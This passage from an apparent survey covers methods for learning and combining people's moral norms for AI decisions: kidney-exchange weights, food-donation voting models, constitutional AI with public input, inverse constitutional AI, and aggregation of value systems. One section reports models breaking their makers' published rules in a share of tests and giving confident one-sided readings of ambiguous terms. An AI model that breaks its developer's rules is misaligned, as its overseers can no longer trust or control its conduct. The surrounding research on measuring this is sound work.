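The first patient's separate score is more than four times the second's, but Freedman and colleagues caution that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. The scores reflect how consistently people choose one patient over another. If everyone preferred the first patient, even slightly, the gap would be very large.

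The adapted algorithm works in two steps. It finds the largest number of patients, Q, who can receive a kidney. Then, among the sets of swaps that reach Q, it picks the one with the highest total score:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{matched}} w_v \quad \text{subject to } |\text{matched}| \ge Q$$

Here w_v is the separate score of patient v. The number of transplants takes strict priority over the scores. The researchers didn't let the scores reduce that number because they had never asked anyone to weigh, say, two favoured patients against three others.

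The researchers compared the two algorithms in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Both algorithms matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard one matched every type of patient at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type. Almost all the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient. They then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results barely changed. Errors in the scores would therefore matter mainly if they changed the order of the patients.

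Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and don't recommend using these weights in a real kidney exchange. They say a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons, and would need more than two values for age.

### Models of stakeholders that vote on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a separate model for each person instead of pooling everyone's answers. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors like grocery stores to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

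Over a year, 23 people took part, drawn from staff, volunteers, donors and representatives of recipient organisations, but only 15 completed every session. The features came from an earlier study of what these groups considered fair. They included travel time, the recipient organisation's size, how recently it had received food, and poverty and income in the neighbourhood it serves. The researchers left out the type of organisation because it might prompt assumptions about the race, gender or age of the people helped.

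Each participant answered 40 to 50 randomly generated comparisons, and 13 of them later answered 50 to 100 more. The researchers fitted the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry that assumes normally distributed variation in people's judgements. With the weights suitably scaled, it gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\sum_j \beta_j (x_j^A - x_j^B)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, giving points to each feature.

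The researchers then tested both kinds of model on 50 new comparisons. Among the 14 people with results for both, the learned models matched 83% of answers on average, and the handwritten rules matched 78%. An earlier paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), had reported roughly 90% accuracy for the food models. The learned models' accuracy varied widely between people, from 56%, barely better than guessing, to 94%.

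Ten of the 15 people who compared their handwritten rule with their learned model chose the learned model. One representative of a recipient organisation kept his handwritten rule, even though it matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. A staff member's handwritten rule emphasised poverty and income, while the model learned from her comparisons emphasised travel time, because comparing cases made her think about daily operations. She chose the learned model because she found it more realistic. A foundation that used only one of the two methods would not notice that they can produce different priorities for the same person.

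For each donation, every person's model ranks the eligible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. Participants proposed the weights, which averaged 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Because only three staff members took part, each of their models had about 15% of the total vote. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice.

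The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with the dispatchers' decisions. *WeBuildAI* reports these results, where a Gini index of 0 means that every organisation received the same number of donations and 100 means that one received them all:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Models' vote |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
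| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread donations more evenly and sent more to poorer areas, without lengthening drives. Some of its advantage may come from having an easier task than the dispatchers, because the simulation included only some of the practical constraints they faced. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent the people who eat the food, and planned to include those people directly in later work.

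### Asking the same question ten times

Both studies assume that a person's answers reveal a lasting priority. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six that were repeated every time with the patients and features in a different order. In the larger of their two studies, they recruited 82 people and analysed the responses of the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

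People made their usual choice more than 99% of the time on three easy questions and 86 to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. The lowest possible figure is 50%, because a person's usual choice is the one they make at least half the time, so 86 to 88% is less stable than it sounds. Judging by the averages and the spread between people, someone asked a controversial question twice would give conflicting answers roughly one time in five. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six questions.

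Haste doesn't seem to explain why people answer the same question differently. On one controversial question, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They changed their minds more often when the model gave the two patients similar scores. Answers in these close cases therefore tend to be less reliable, even though they are the most informative about how a person trades one feature against another.

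This complicates the use of programs that save time by selecting the pairs for which people's answers are hardest to predict. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that, before using this approach, designers need to check their modelling assumptions and how much people's answers are likely to vary.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, while models of two different people agreed about 74% of the time. Part of the 20% disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, because the models agreed only about 88% of the time even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule. The remaining gap of roughly eight points is better evidence than the full 20%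 that people were changing how they decided.

Suppose three members of a five-person committee usually favour Clinic and two usually favour Meals, and each independently departs from their usual choice 14% of the time. A majority would then choose Meals in about 28% of votes.

### What a forced choice leaves out

Some of this apparent instability may be indifference. People in the kidney surveys had to pick one patient, so anyone who saw a tie had to choose arbitrarily. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a tie as a 50% probability, but it can't distinguish a person who considers two patients equal from one who is torn between conflicting duties. Offering "no preference" as an answer would help, and statisticians have extended the model to allow ties. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients still care who is chosen, even when the person deciding is indifferent.

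For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about how they made such choices. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not whether there were one or two. Others ignored small differences, or looked at a second feature only when the patients were close on the first. One gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were similar in other ways. Four people changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their answers.

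A linear model can misrepresent such rules. Suppose someone gives a patient 0 points for having no dependents and 2 points for having one or two. The best straight-line fit to those three values rises by 1 point for each dependent. This halves the difference between having none and having one, and adds a difference between having one and having two that the person doesn't make. The kidney exchange study could not have detected this problem because each of its attributes had only two values.

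More flexible models don't necessarily predict better, though. Several food rescue participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, which a straight line can't represent. Lee and colleagues tried curved functions, but accuracy fell slightly because there were more weights to fit from the same few answers. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) instead learns a rule for how each person treats each feature. Its predictions of kidney decisions were at least as good as those of other approaches, and a person can inspect the rules.

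The same weight can also reflect different norms. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed counted past drinking because it might predict how well a patient would look after a new kidney. Others thought patients should bear responsibility for what they had done. Both groups might choose the lighter drinker every time but disagree about a patient who has completed treatment for alcoholism. Many people also used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. The kidney exchange survey gave patients' ages but not their life expectancies, so the large weight on age may partly reflect expected benefit. An exchange that already accounted for life expectancy could count it twice by using that weight.

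### Whose answers they are

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a simulated car to choose between staying on course and swerving left or right when a crash was unavoidable. They wrote 200 scenarios and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The car was supposed to minimise casualties, but it did so in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. Always swerving left would have minimised casualties in half of the 200 scenarios. The car often sacrificed its own occupants instead, as the raters had favoured. When the researchers removed the human feedback from training, accuracy improved substantially.

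The paper's abstract concludes that this kind of training captures ethics "as humans live it". But the preferences came from only two people, both from a college population. The paper warns that its findings describe what those two raters preferred, so a car trained with other raters might behave differently.

Larger groups can be unrepresentative too. Nearly all of the food rescue participants were white, and all had volunteered for the study. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) still uses their answers in its experiments, with 45 comparisons from each of 19 participants.

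### Better than an arbitrary choice?

Supporters of these methods can reply that a kidney exchange has to break ties between patients somehow, whatever researchers think of survey data, and that a noisy model of people's considered priorities may be better than an arbitrary feature of the software. People can also inspect an explicit model and object to it. Conitzer, in *Social Choice for Moral AI*, suggests that a system built from many people's judgements might outperform any one of them, because individual errors get outvoted. This works only if the errors are independent. If most people overestimate the danger of skin cancer in remission, for example, voting won't correct the mistake.

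The reply is convincing for food donations. The dispatchers' choices were heavily skewed, partly because they tended to remember organisations they had recently helped, and the models' vote reduced the imbalance. The reply is less convincing for kidneys. In the simulations, the standard algorithm's arbitrary choices gave every type of patient about the same chance of a transplant. Learned weights would disadvantage the same people each time, so an error in the weights would repeatedly harm older patients or heavy drinkers with hard-to-match blood types. However, many real exchanges already use weights set by a committee, often without a clear explanation, and a survey-based model may look better compared with those weights than with an even chance.

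People's answers were consistent when one patient was clearly ahead but unreliable when the patients were close. A system could therefore use the learned weights only when the gap in scores is wide, and draw lots otherwise.

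## Starting from stated principles

The methods so far all infer the norm from what people mark, do or choose. The foundation could instead start with a principle its members already endorse, such as "treat applicants fairly". It would then not need to collect examples, but someone would have to turn the principle into a calculation, and two careful people can arrive at different calculations.

### From a sentence to a test

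The committee has to choose a principle, define its terms, write a test that a program can apply to each option, and decide what happens when two principles conflict. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) helps with the choice by distinguishing ethical principles from broad themes such as privacy, transparency and fairness, which it calls "AI keystones". An ethical principle is a rule, inferred from a philosophical theory, that a system could carry out, so "treat applicants fairly" is still only a theme. One example of a principle is maximin, which picks whatever is best for the person who is worst off.

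Suppose the foundation receives 60 applications for small grants, 40 from the north of the city and 20 from the south, and wants its system to recommend a shortlist of 15. "Applicants" could mean the charities or the people they serve. The committee decides that it means the charities, and that treating them fairly means a charity's district should not affect its chances. This sounds precise but still allows at least two tests. Equal selection requires the same share of all applications to succeed in each district. Equal opportunity requires the same share of the sound ones to succeed:

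$$\frac{s_N}{n_N} = \frac{s_S}{n_S} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{t_N}{q_N} = \frac{t_S}{q_S}$$

Here n is the number of applications from a district and s is the number shortlisted, while q and t count only the applications that reviewers consider sound. Reviewers consider 20 northern and 5 southern applications sound. If the system shortlists only sound ones, the results are:

| Shortlist | Share of all applications, north and south | Share of sound applications, north and south |
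|---|---|---|
| 10 north, 5 south | 25% and 25% | 50% and 100% |
| 12 north, 3 south | 30% and 15% | 60% and 60% |

Each shortlist passes one test and fails the other. A shortlist of 15 can pass both only by including unsound applications. The best shortlist that passes both has ten sound applications and five unsound ones, and leaves out fifteen other sound ones.

The committee can't choose between the tests by arithmetic alone. If southern charities write weaker applications because they can't afford professional help, the reviewers' verdicts partly reflect how much money a charity has, and equal opportunity carries that effect into the result. If the verdicts are reliable, equal selection gives a sound northern application half the chance of a sound southern one. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that common statistical measures of fairness can't always be satisfied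 together, and that calling a result biased presupposes a standard of what people are owed.

When principles conflict, the committee has to make a further decision. If the charter also requires the committee to serve the people in greatest need, and most of them live in the south, that principle favours the first shortlist even if the committee has adopted equal opportunity. The committee could weight the two principles or give one strict priority.

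### Why facts about people are not enough

The main argument for starting with principles is that what people do or prefer doesn't by itself show what they ought to do. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) bases this argument on the philosopher Daniel Singer's claim that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. For example, "few people are honest" does not imply that dishonesty is right. Likewise, if all ten hospitals in the earlier example had skipped consent, constraint inference would have found no consent norm. That result would correctly describe the hospitals, but it would give the foundation no reason to think that skipping consent was acceptable.

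Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people show would close the logical gap. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, an earlier version of the work, reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Designers can choose better examples, but they then rely on their own principles to choose them. One robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but it might have learned to jostle people if it had been trained on a crowded New York street.

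The same problem arises when designers leave a feature out. Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save, didn't include race or ethnicity. Kim and his co-authors call this omission an ethical choice and say that, because of it, the resulting values neither accurately describe a culture nor provide an ethically grounded standard.

They also object to GenEth's use of ethicists' verdicts. To check whether experts tend to get ethics right, researchers would already need to know the right principles. Several studies have found that irrelevant factors sway professional ethicists' judgements about as much as other people's.

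The committee's marked cases can still be useful. The foundation may have a good reason to treat its members' considered verdicts as binding, for instance that the members answer to donors for the money. That reason is itself normative, so it closes the gap if someone states it and can defend it. The objection is much stronger against a system that copies whatever behaviour was recorded.

### Principles supply the test, data supply the facts

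Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid approach that takes its ethical standards entirely from principles, not from learning from data. The principles imply a "test proposition" that must be true for an action to be ethical, and observation shows whether it is true. The system has to store each decision as an action plan, pairing an action A with the reasons C that the agent takes to justify it.

Their generalisation principle asks whether the plan could still work if everyone adopted it:

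$$\Diamond_a P\left(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\right)$$

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that". A shoplifter steals a watch because they want it and can get away with taking it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would add security and nobody would get away with it, so the plan would fail. Shop owners can tell researchers how they would respond to widespread theft, but their answers are relevant only because of the principle.

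Whether an action passes the test depends on the reasons stated for it. An ambulance crew that uses its siren whenever the siren would save time fails if drivers would start ignoring sirens that sounded on every trip. A crew that uses its siren only when a patient's life is in danger would probably pass, because its siren would still be rare.

The utility principle requires the agent to choose, from the actions that pass the other tests, one it can rationally believe will do the most good overall. Local custom is one of the facts that affect this choice. Pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where nobody expects it but may be fine where drivers make allowances, so the same principle can lead to different driving rules in two countries.

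The autonomy principle forbids plans that the agent must regard as incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. In one example, a driver who brakes for a pedestrian may cause a crash with the car behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that braking doesn't violate the other driver's autonomy, because avoiding a crash is possible, "even if this is improbable". Braking may well be right, but this reasoning is worrying because a hospital project that would very probably leak patients' files could also pass the autonomy test, on the grounds that it might not leak them. The utility principle would account for the probability of a leak, but a chance constraint limits that probability directly.

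For Records, the plan might be "If using patients' files without asking would save time, and patients will go on telling doctors everything, use the files." A survey could show whether patients would hold back information if every hospital did this. If they would, the plan fails the generalisation test. Otherwise, the objection to Records would have to come from autonomy, since some patients plan to keep their diagnosis between themselves and their doctor.

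A committee creates another difficulty, because a vote doesn't produce a single set of reasons. Ana may support Records for its speed and Ben for the lives it could save, and one of their plans might pass the system's test while the other fails. The foundation would need to write down a reason for the group before the system could test it. Kim and colleagues' proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. They describe their three principles as necessary conditions and don't claim that the list is complete.

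### Several principles in one system

Woodgate and Ajmeri reviewed 60 papers to find which principles computer scientists had used, and arranged the principles in a tree with 25 nodes. Utilitarianism came up far more often than "do no harm". Many papers referred only to "deontology" or "consequentialism" without saying which version they meant. Woodgate and Ajmeri cite the proposal by Greene and colleagues and the GenEth paper as examples of this. They found that a designer has to define welfare before applying a principle. For a school breakfast project, welfare might mean meals eaten, money saved or days of school attended.

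A heating simulation shows how much the choice of principle can matter in a group decision. In *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences*, Woodgate (2023) had software agents propose their preferences at each step, and a central module then applied a principle to reach a joint decision. In preliminary results, maximin was best at raising payoffs, while egalitarianism was best for an equal distribution. Both principles count as fairness, but they can easily conflict. If one setting gives two residents 5 and 8 units of comfort and another gives them 4 each, the first is better under maximin and the second under strict equality.

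*Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports on agents that learn norms while following maximin. Their simulated societies were fairer, had higher welfare and developed more cooperative norms than societies without the principle. Maximin is designed to help the worst-off, so the gain in welfare is more interesting than the gain in fairness. In another simulation, where agents harvested berries, those that combined several principles produced fairer and more sustainable societies than those that followed only one. The best way to combine the principles varied with the scenario, so designers still have to choose a method.

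### The choice of principle is also a judgement

A defender of learning from cases can use the is-ought argument against stated principles too. The founders wrote a principle into the charter, but that is also just a fact about some people and doesn't show that the principle is right. Kim and colleagues would reply that their principles follow from the logic of acting for reasons, but they explicitly leave the defence of that view to other work. Woodgate and Ajmeri's tree contains many alternatives, and *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* warns that building in one moral doctrine may impose it on people who reasonably reject it.

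People who start from the same question can still reach conflicting principles. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what people would choose if they didn't know who in society they would be. As Neuman explains, Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone and arrived at utilitarianism, while Rawls gave priority to the worst-off. If one policy gives three people 9, 9 and 3 units of welfare and another gives them 6, 6 and 5, Harsanyi's chooser takes the first and Rawls's takes the second. They differ because Harsanyi and Rawls made different assumptions about rational choice and risk.

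In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, and that they don't need to find the true moral principles. This makes a written principle attractive for the foundation, even though choosing one takes judgement, because members can object to it before the system uses it.

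### Language models as readers

The committee could seemingly avoid this translation work by giving a language model its charter and a proposal and asking whether the two are compatible. The model would then define the terms and apply the test by itself.

Developers already rely on this ability to train models. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, uses a written list of principles called a constitution. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the steps:

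1. Developers start with a model that follows instructions, including harmful ones, and collect its answers to harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer against a principle drawn at random, and the original model revises the answer. They repeat this with new principles.
3. The developers train a new model on the revised answers, along with some ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers. A model judges which of each pair better fits a randomly drawn principle, and the developers use these judgements for further training.

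*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than the unexplained choices of hired raters. But because the principles are drawn at random, no step decides which one takes priority when two conflict. The outcome depends on how often each is drawn and how the judging model interprets it. The wording of the principles also matters. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model fairly harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour.

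### Principles from the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let members of the public write the constitution. They recruited 1,002 US adults, who proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. After removing duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered unsuitable, the researchers kept 275. Voting patterns split the participants into two opinion groups, and each statement s received a score for its support across the groups:

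$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The product penalises statements that one group dislikes. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.45, while 70% support in both gives 0.49. In a simple vote, the first statement would win by 77% to 70% if the first group were twice as large as the second. The cut-off for the constitution was about 0.72, so a statement needed at least roughly 72% support in each group to be included. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This description is fair because a minority too small or scattered to form its own group does not have this protection.

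Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, rather than by deciding how much agreement is enough. They also rewrote statements to suit the training method, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, but the public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

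They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models were about equally good at mathematics and language tasks, and the one with the public constitution had lower bias scores in all nine social categories tested. This shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. However, the researchers did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles, so the result does not show that the model does what the public asked. They also left the models to decide trade-offs between principles.

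### Recovering principles from choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start with people's choices between pairs of answers, and look for a short list of principles c that lets a language model M reproduce those choices:

$$\max_c \ \text{agreement}\left(p_o,\, p_M(c)\right) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here p_o is the set of original choices, p_M(c) is the set of choices the model makes when it follows c, and n is the maximum number of principles. A model proposes principles that might explain each choice. The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well each remaining principle predicts the data and keeps the best predictors.

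In one test, the researchers reversed people's choices so that a model's usual judgment of which answer was better would be wrong. From 65 reversed pairs, the program produced principles that helped GPT-4o match 66% of new reversed choices, compared with 27% without them. With 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. A written constitution therefore isn't enough if the model applying it can't override its default preferences.

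The recovered principles describe the choices but may not be the reasons behind them. Findeis and colleagues note that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well. Some of theirs included a rule favouring wordy answers, which few of the raters would have endorsed. This makes the method more useful for criticising past decisions than for setting a norm. If the foundation ran it on old grants and got "prefer proposals from large hospitals", the committee could compare that rule with its charter and ask what had gone wrong.

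### How consistently models apply a principle

When written principles settle a question, a strong model usually finds the answer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a constitution and 240 new questions about it, and the model answered 98.3% correctly. Human reviewers agreed with the official answer on all 60 questions they checked, so the questions left little room for interpretation.

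Vague rules applied to ordinary conversations give much worse results. He and colleagues asked five openly available models whether chatbot answers complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising universal equality, they failed to do so in over 85%. But unanimity is a demanding standard. If five models each independently departed from a shared verdict only 13% of the time, they would still disagree in about half the cases. People in the kidney study departed from their own usual answers to controversial questions about that often.

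*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) helps explain why the two results differ. It separates cases where the relevant principles agree from cases where they conflict or where none favours either answer. Judges have to use discretion in the second group. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), such cases make up a large part of the data used to train models, and judges sometimes disagree even when the principles agree. The principles a system enforces can therefore differ from the ones its designers wrote down.

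A model may also break a rule that it interprets correctly. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against their makers' published rules. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's strictest rules in 36% of tests, but it was released sixteen months before the version of the rules used in the tests. On a smaller set of tests, GPT-5.5, released four months after that version, broke them 32% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Two Claude models broke Anthropic's strictest rules in 0% and 3% of tests. Some of these violations may not be real, because the researchers' method tended to drop qualifications from the rules. The three models used as judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, but their scores for a single model differed by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. *SpecEval* (2025) found a gap of nearly 20% between companies in how reliably their models followed the company's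 own guidelines.

For a committee, a confident answer can be worse than an inconsistent one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a legal dispute over whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. A model answered yes or no depending on the prompt, each time with a tidy explanation that didn't mention the other reading. If the foundation asked a model whether files without names are still "personal records", a single answer could hide the point on which Dan and Ana disagree.

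The foundation could instead ask several models and treat disagreement as a sign that the charter needs work. He and colleagues found that telling all the models how to read a rule, such as narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement, although the best instruction varied by rule. They also had a program rewrite rules until different readings led to the same verdict more often. Their formula can include a penalty for changing a rule too much. This matters because a program could also increase agreement by changing what the rule means. "Reject every project that uses patient files" is easier to apply consistently than a rule about consent, but it would block projects whose patients had all agreed.

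## Combining the norms of several people

Dan and Ana can endorse the same charter and still disagree about whether files without names count as personal records. The foundation may learn five different norms from its members, whichever method it uses, and it must still decide which one the system should enforce.

### What a value system contains

Two people can differ in how much a value matters to them or in what they think serves it. Western mourners wear black out of respect, for example, while many Asian mourners wear white for the same reason. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, keep the two differences apart by defining a value system as four things: a set of values, a set of options, a table of how far a person thinks each option serves each value, and that person's preferences among the values. The preferences can be a ranking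 or a set of weights that add up to 1. With weights, a simple way to score option x for person i is

$$S_i(x) = \sum_v \omega_i(v)\, a_i(v, x)$$

Here ωᵢ(v) is the weight person i gives to value v, and aᵢ(v, x) is that person's judgment of how far x serves v. Suppose three committee members agree that Clinic scores 0.9 on privacy and 0.6 on health, but disagree about Records.

| | Ana | Carla | Dan |
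|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on privacy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Weight on health | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| How far Records serves privacy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| How far Records serves health | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score for Records | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Score for Clinic | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Ana and Carla both prefer Records, but only Carla is willing to give up privacy for it. If the hospital admitted that anyone could work out whose files they were, Ana would probably change her mind and Carla would not. A system that stored only votes would miss this difference. Ana and Dan have the same weights but reach opposite conclusions, so a system that stored only weights would miss their disagreement.

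### One group norm, with an adjustable exponent

Lera-Leri and colleagues combine the members' readings first and their preferences second, using the same formula for both. For each entry, the program looks for the group number g that minimises

$$\left(\sum_i h_i\, |x_i - g|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Here xᵢ is person i's number, hᵢ is that person's influence, and p is an exponent of 1 or more that the designer chooses. Suppose the five members have equal influence and give privacy the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9.

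| Exponent p | Group weight | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | about 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

At p = 1 the program minimises total disagreement, which gives the median, here 0.2. Raising the group weight above 0.2 would bring it closer to one member and further from the other four. At p = 2 the program minimises the sum of the squared gaps, so the distant member counts for more and the result is the mean. As p grows without limit, only the largest gap matters, and the result is the midpoint between the two most extreme members.

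Following earlier work on social choice, Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. These labels are loose, because the formula measures the distance between numbers, and a gap of 0.4 may matter far more to one member than to another. At p = ∞ the influence terms also have no effect, so one member at 0.9 and fifty at 0.1 get a group weight of 0.5.

### Results for energy policy and European values

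The first test used responses from 795 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. In 2020 they had divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. Researchers had used the explanations to identify five values, such as cost-effectiveness and care for nature, and to estimate which values each resident connected with which policy. They recorded these estimates as a table of ones and zeros.

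The group's table was useless at both ends of the range of p, because all six policies tied. At p = 1, every entry was 0 because no connection appeared in a majority of residents' tables. The most common one, between leadership and the policy of letting the municipality take charge, appeared in only 45%. At p = ∞, every entry was 0.5 because each connection had at least one resident for it and one against. At p = 2, each entry was the share of residents who made the connection, which at least distinguished the policies.

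The ranking of the values was more stable. Cost-effectiveness came first at every reported whole-number p from 2 to 10, tied with nature at p = 1, and tied with all the other values at p = ∞. Raising p from 1 to ∞ reduced the largest gap between a resident's ranking and the group's from three places to two, but increased the average gap by up to 8%.

The second test used survey data from 34 European countries. Each country's weight on "religiosity" was the share of its people who called religion important in their lives, and the remaining share was its weight on "permissiveness". This measure is crude, since someone who isn't religious may still disapprove of divorce. A group weight above 0.5 means Europe as a whole puts religiosity ahead of permissiveness.

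| Exponent p | Weight on religiosity, all countries equal | Weight on religiosity, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, the preferred value changes between p = 2 and p = 3. Large countries such as Germany and France lean towards permissiveness, but their size matters less as p rises. At p = ∞, the result is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), and the other 32 countries have no effect.

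The effect of a given p also depends on the data. Lera-Leri and colleagues found that the p whose result lies halfway between the two extremes was near 3 for the Dutch residents and between 2 and 3 for the European countries. They advise decision-makers to plot each result's distance from the two extremes before choosing p, and to check the readings and the preferences separately, because the same p can give a result closer to the majority in one and closer to the outliers in the other.

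### Several group norms instead of one

In the five-member example, a group weight of 0.5 differs from every member's preferred weight by at least 0.3. If a population contains several camps, describing each camp may be more accurate than choosing a position between them that nobody holds.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, learn the camps from people's choices. Their program assumes that everyone has roughly the same understanding of what serves each value, and looks for groups that weight the values differently. It assigns each person to the set of weights that best predicts their choices, refits each set to the people assigned to it, and repeats. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn scores into predictions. They tested it on 388 people in Switzerland who had each chosen between two train routes nine times,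 and assumed that the choices reflected three values: saving time, saving money and comfort.

| Group | People, on average | Main weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The three sets of weights matched 84.5% of choices, compared with 80.7% for a single set. That is about one more correct prediction for every three people, and adding groups tends to improve the fit whether or not the groups are real. The purpose of the trips, which the program was not given, is better evidence that they are. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the whole sample, as one would expect if the group consisted of people in a hurry.

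The researchers preferred three groups because two matched only 81.5% of choices, although two scored best on their own index, which rewards both a good fit and clear differences between groups. The comfort weights also call for some caution. When one route had fewer changes and the other ran more often, the researchers let the program rank either as more comfortable, and they suspect that it set these rankings to fit the choices.

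*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to tasks with many steps, where the program also learns how to act for each group. The tests used only simulated people. In a driving task, 28 simulated people held 14 different value systems, which the program reduced to between four and six groups. These groups matched 91% of the preferences in the test data, but they merged most of the 14 systems with others.

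A clustering program puts everyone in some group, including people who fit none of them well. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, instead give each person a tolerance, a limit on how far an agreement may depart from their own value system. Software acting for each person links up with others who are close enough, moves towards their numbers, and drops a link if the gap grows too wide. People who remain linked end up with a shared value system. Each person's satisfaction with a proposed set of weights ω is

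$$u_i(\omega) = -\sum_v \left(\frac{\omega(v) - \omega_i(v)}{1 - \omega_i(v)}\right)^2$$

The denominator makes people very resistant to changes in the weights of the values they care about most. The same change in a value's weight lowers satisfaction 81 times as much for someone who gave it 0.9 as for someone who gave it 0.1. Because agreements maximise total satisfaction, single-minded people have far more influence over the weight of their favourite value, which gives others a reason to pretend to be single-minded.

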